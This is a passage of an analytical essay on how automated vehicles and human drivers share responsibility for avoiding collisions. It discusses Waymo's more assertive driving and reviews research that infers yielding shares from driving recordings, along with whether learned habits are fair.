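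Ludwick's stated reason for the change is disruption, which includes more than people exploiting the cars' caution. A car that waits too long also delays the drivers behind it, who haven't taken advantage of anyone. A passenger told Bindley that the cars had become agile enough to use downtown. But the change shifts some of the burden to other people, such as a pedestrian who described being taken off guard when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had walked past the front of it.

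Bindley's examples of the new style are anecdotes, and some involve rule-breaking that Waymo says it doesn't intend. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but California law did not yet let them cite a car without a driver. Waymo, whose cars had driven 100 million driverless miles, reported 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have. That figure describes its overall record, so it can't show how the extra assertiveness affected safety.

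A fleet can gain more from assertiveness than a single driver can. Other road users rarely meet the same driver twice, but they may meet hundreds of cars that run the same software, and what they learn from one applies to all. The simulator results suggest that a company could exploit this by having its cars take priority even where they don't have the right of way. Liability for crashes limits how assertive the company would want its cars to be, as in the game between drivers and a manufacturer described earlier.

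The published cut-in study can't show how drivers have responded to the change, because its recordings come from a dataset that Waymo introduced in 2021. Repeating the analysis on recordings from before and after the change would be a good test. If drivers had been relying on the cars' caution, the gaps they accept should have grown.

### Inferring shares of the duty from recordings

Designers who want an automated vehicle to take on neither too much nor too little responsibility for safety could copy how human drivers already divide it. They would have to estimate that division from recordings, which show what each driver did but not what the driver would have preferred to do.

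Suppose a camera records the two robots in the corridor approaching each other, robot 1 at 0.75 metres per second and robot 2 at 0.25, so that their combined speed is just within the limit of 1. These speeds don't show how much each robot slowed down to meet the limit. If both would otherwise have driven at 1 metre per second, robot 2 made three quarters of the correction. If robot 2 would have driven at 0.25 anyway, it gave up nothing and robot 1 made the whole correction.

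Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, recognize this problem and try to do without the drivers' preferences. They used recordings from Boston's Seaport district. Their model first splits a control barrier condition evenly between two drivers, and a neural network then adjusts each driver's part based on an image of the road layout and the cars' relative movement. Training pushes every driver's part as high as the recorded actions allow, which amounts to assuming that drivers were doing about as much as they had to.

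The learned division of responsibility matches common expectations. The car behind has more of the duty to avoid a collision than the car in front, and a car stopped at an intersection must keep out of the way of one already crossing. A safety filter then applied the learned shares to a simulated car whose ordinary controller had been set to accelerate too readily.

| Measure | Worst-case caution | Even split | Learned shares |
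|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving that breaks the condition | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Time off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance measure | 290.21 | 309.21 | 307.84 |

The learned shares appear to be as safe as worst-case caution while allowing nearly as much progress as an even split. But there were only 120 simulated runs, so if the safety figures are per run, they amount to one violation against three. The even split fitted the recordings of real drivers slightly better than the learned shares did.

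*Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) uses a weighted safety filter instead and looks for the weights that best reproduce what people did. A hand-made rule supplies each driver's preferred action, which the method requires. The method recovered the true weights on artificial data, where they were known. The human data came from pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance, as at a motorway junction.

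When one car started behind but was faster, the model learned that the slower car gives way. When both started side by side at the same speed, it learned to split the duty of giving way evenly in every situation. That split averaged what the drivers had done, since sometimes one had let the other pass and sometimes the reverse. It matches neither of the outcomes that work in a narrow corridor, where one car has to wait for the other.

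In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung present a model that gives a range of possible divisions of responsibility, with a probability for each. In an artificial corridor test, the true division was 0.8 to 0.2 half the time and 0.2 to 0.8 the other half, and the model found both. They then applied it to five minutes of drone recordings from one busy intersection, about 30,000 data points, and assumed that every driver wanted to go at 10 metres per second. In the encounter that the paper shows in detail, a car that reached the intersection later took on more of the responsibility, as one would expect.

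Nobody knows the true shares of responsibility in real traffic, so the researchers tested how well the model predicted the cars' paths over the next second. Its predicted positions were off by an average of 0.18 to 0.22 metres along the path, depending on the version. Predicting that all drivers would do what they were assumed to want gave an error of 0.41 metres. A similar network that predicted the cars' acceleration directly, without modelling responsibility, had an error of 0.14 metres.

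Predictive accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model has identified who was giving way to whom. Because most cars at the intersection were driving at a constant speed, two of the five versions gave all drivers equal weights in every scene, which made the shares uninformative. Those two had the lowest average errors, although they missed a car's position by over a metre more often than the others.

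### Why a practised division need not be fair

Even a perfect estimate would describe only what drivers usually do. In the lane-swapping data, the slower driver gave way to the faster one, and a robot that copied this pattern would reward people for speeding up. The faster driver might have had an urgent reason or just been impatient, and the slower one might have yielded out of courtesy or fear. The habit can be a generalized Nash equilibrium in any of these cases. The fitted weights work like Rosen's. They describe the terms on which drivers gave way, but not whether anyone ought to accept them.

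An established habit is still worth following, because two drivers with different expectations can do worse than if they shared either one. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car that wanted to merge ahead of another. When both cars expected the same one to go first, they completed the manoeuvre in an average of 4.9 or 6.3 seconds, depending on which one it was. They never finished within the ten-second limit when each expected the other to go first, and almost never finished safely when each tried to go first. A car and the driver behind it are therefore safer when both expect that driver to brake, even if a different division of the burden would be fairer.

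Yielding habits now depend partly on how companies program their cars. When people in the simulator had the right of way over the vehicle that never yielded, they still gave way in 70 of 74 trials. A model fitted to those trials would probably give the humans most of the duty to yield, because they did most of the yielding. Recordings of a very deferential fleet would instead make it look normal for automated vehicles to wait. A designer who trained the next generation of cars on such data would carry the earlier programming choice forward as if it were a social norm.
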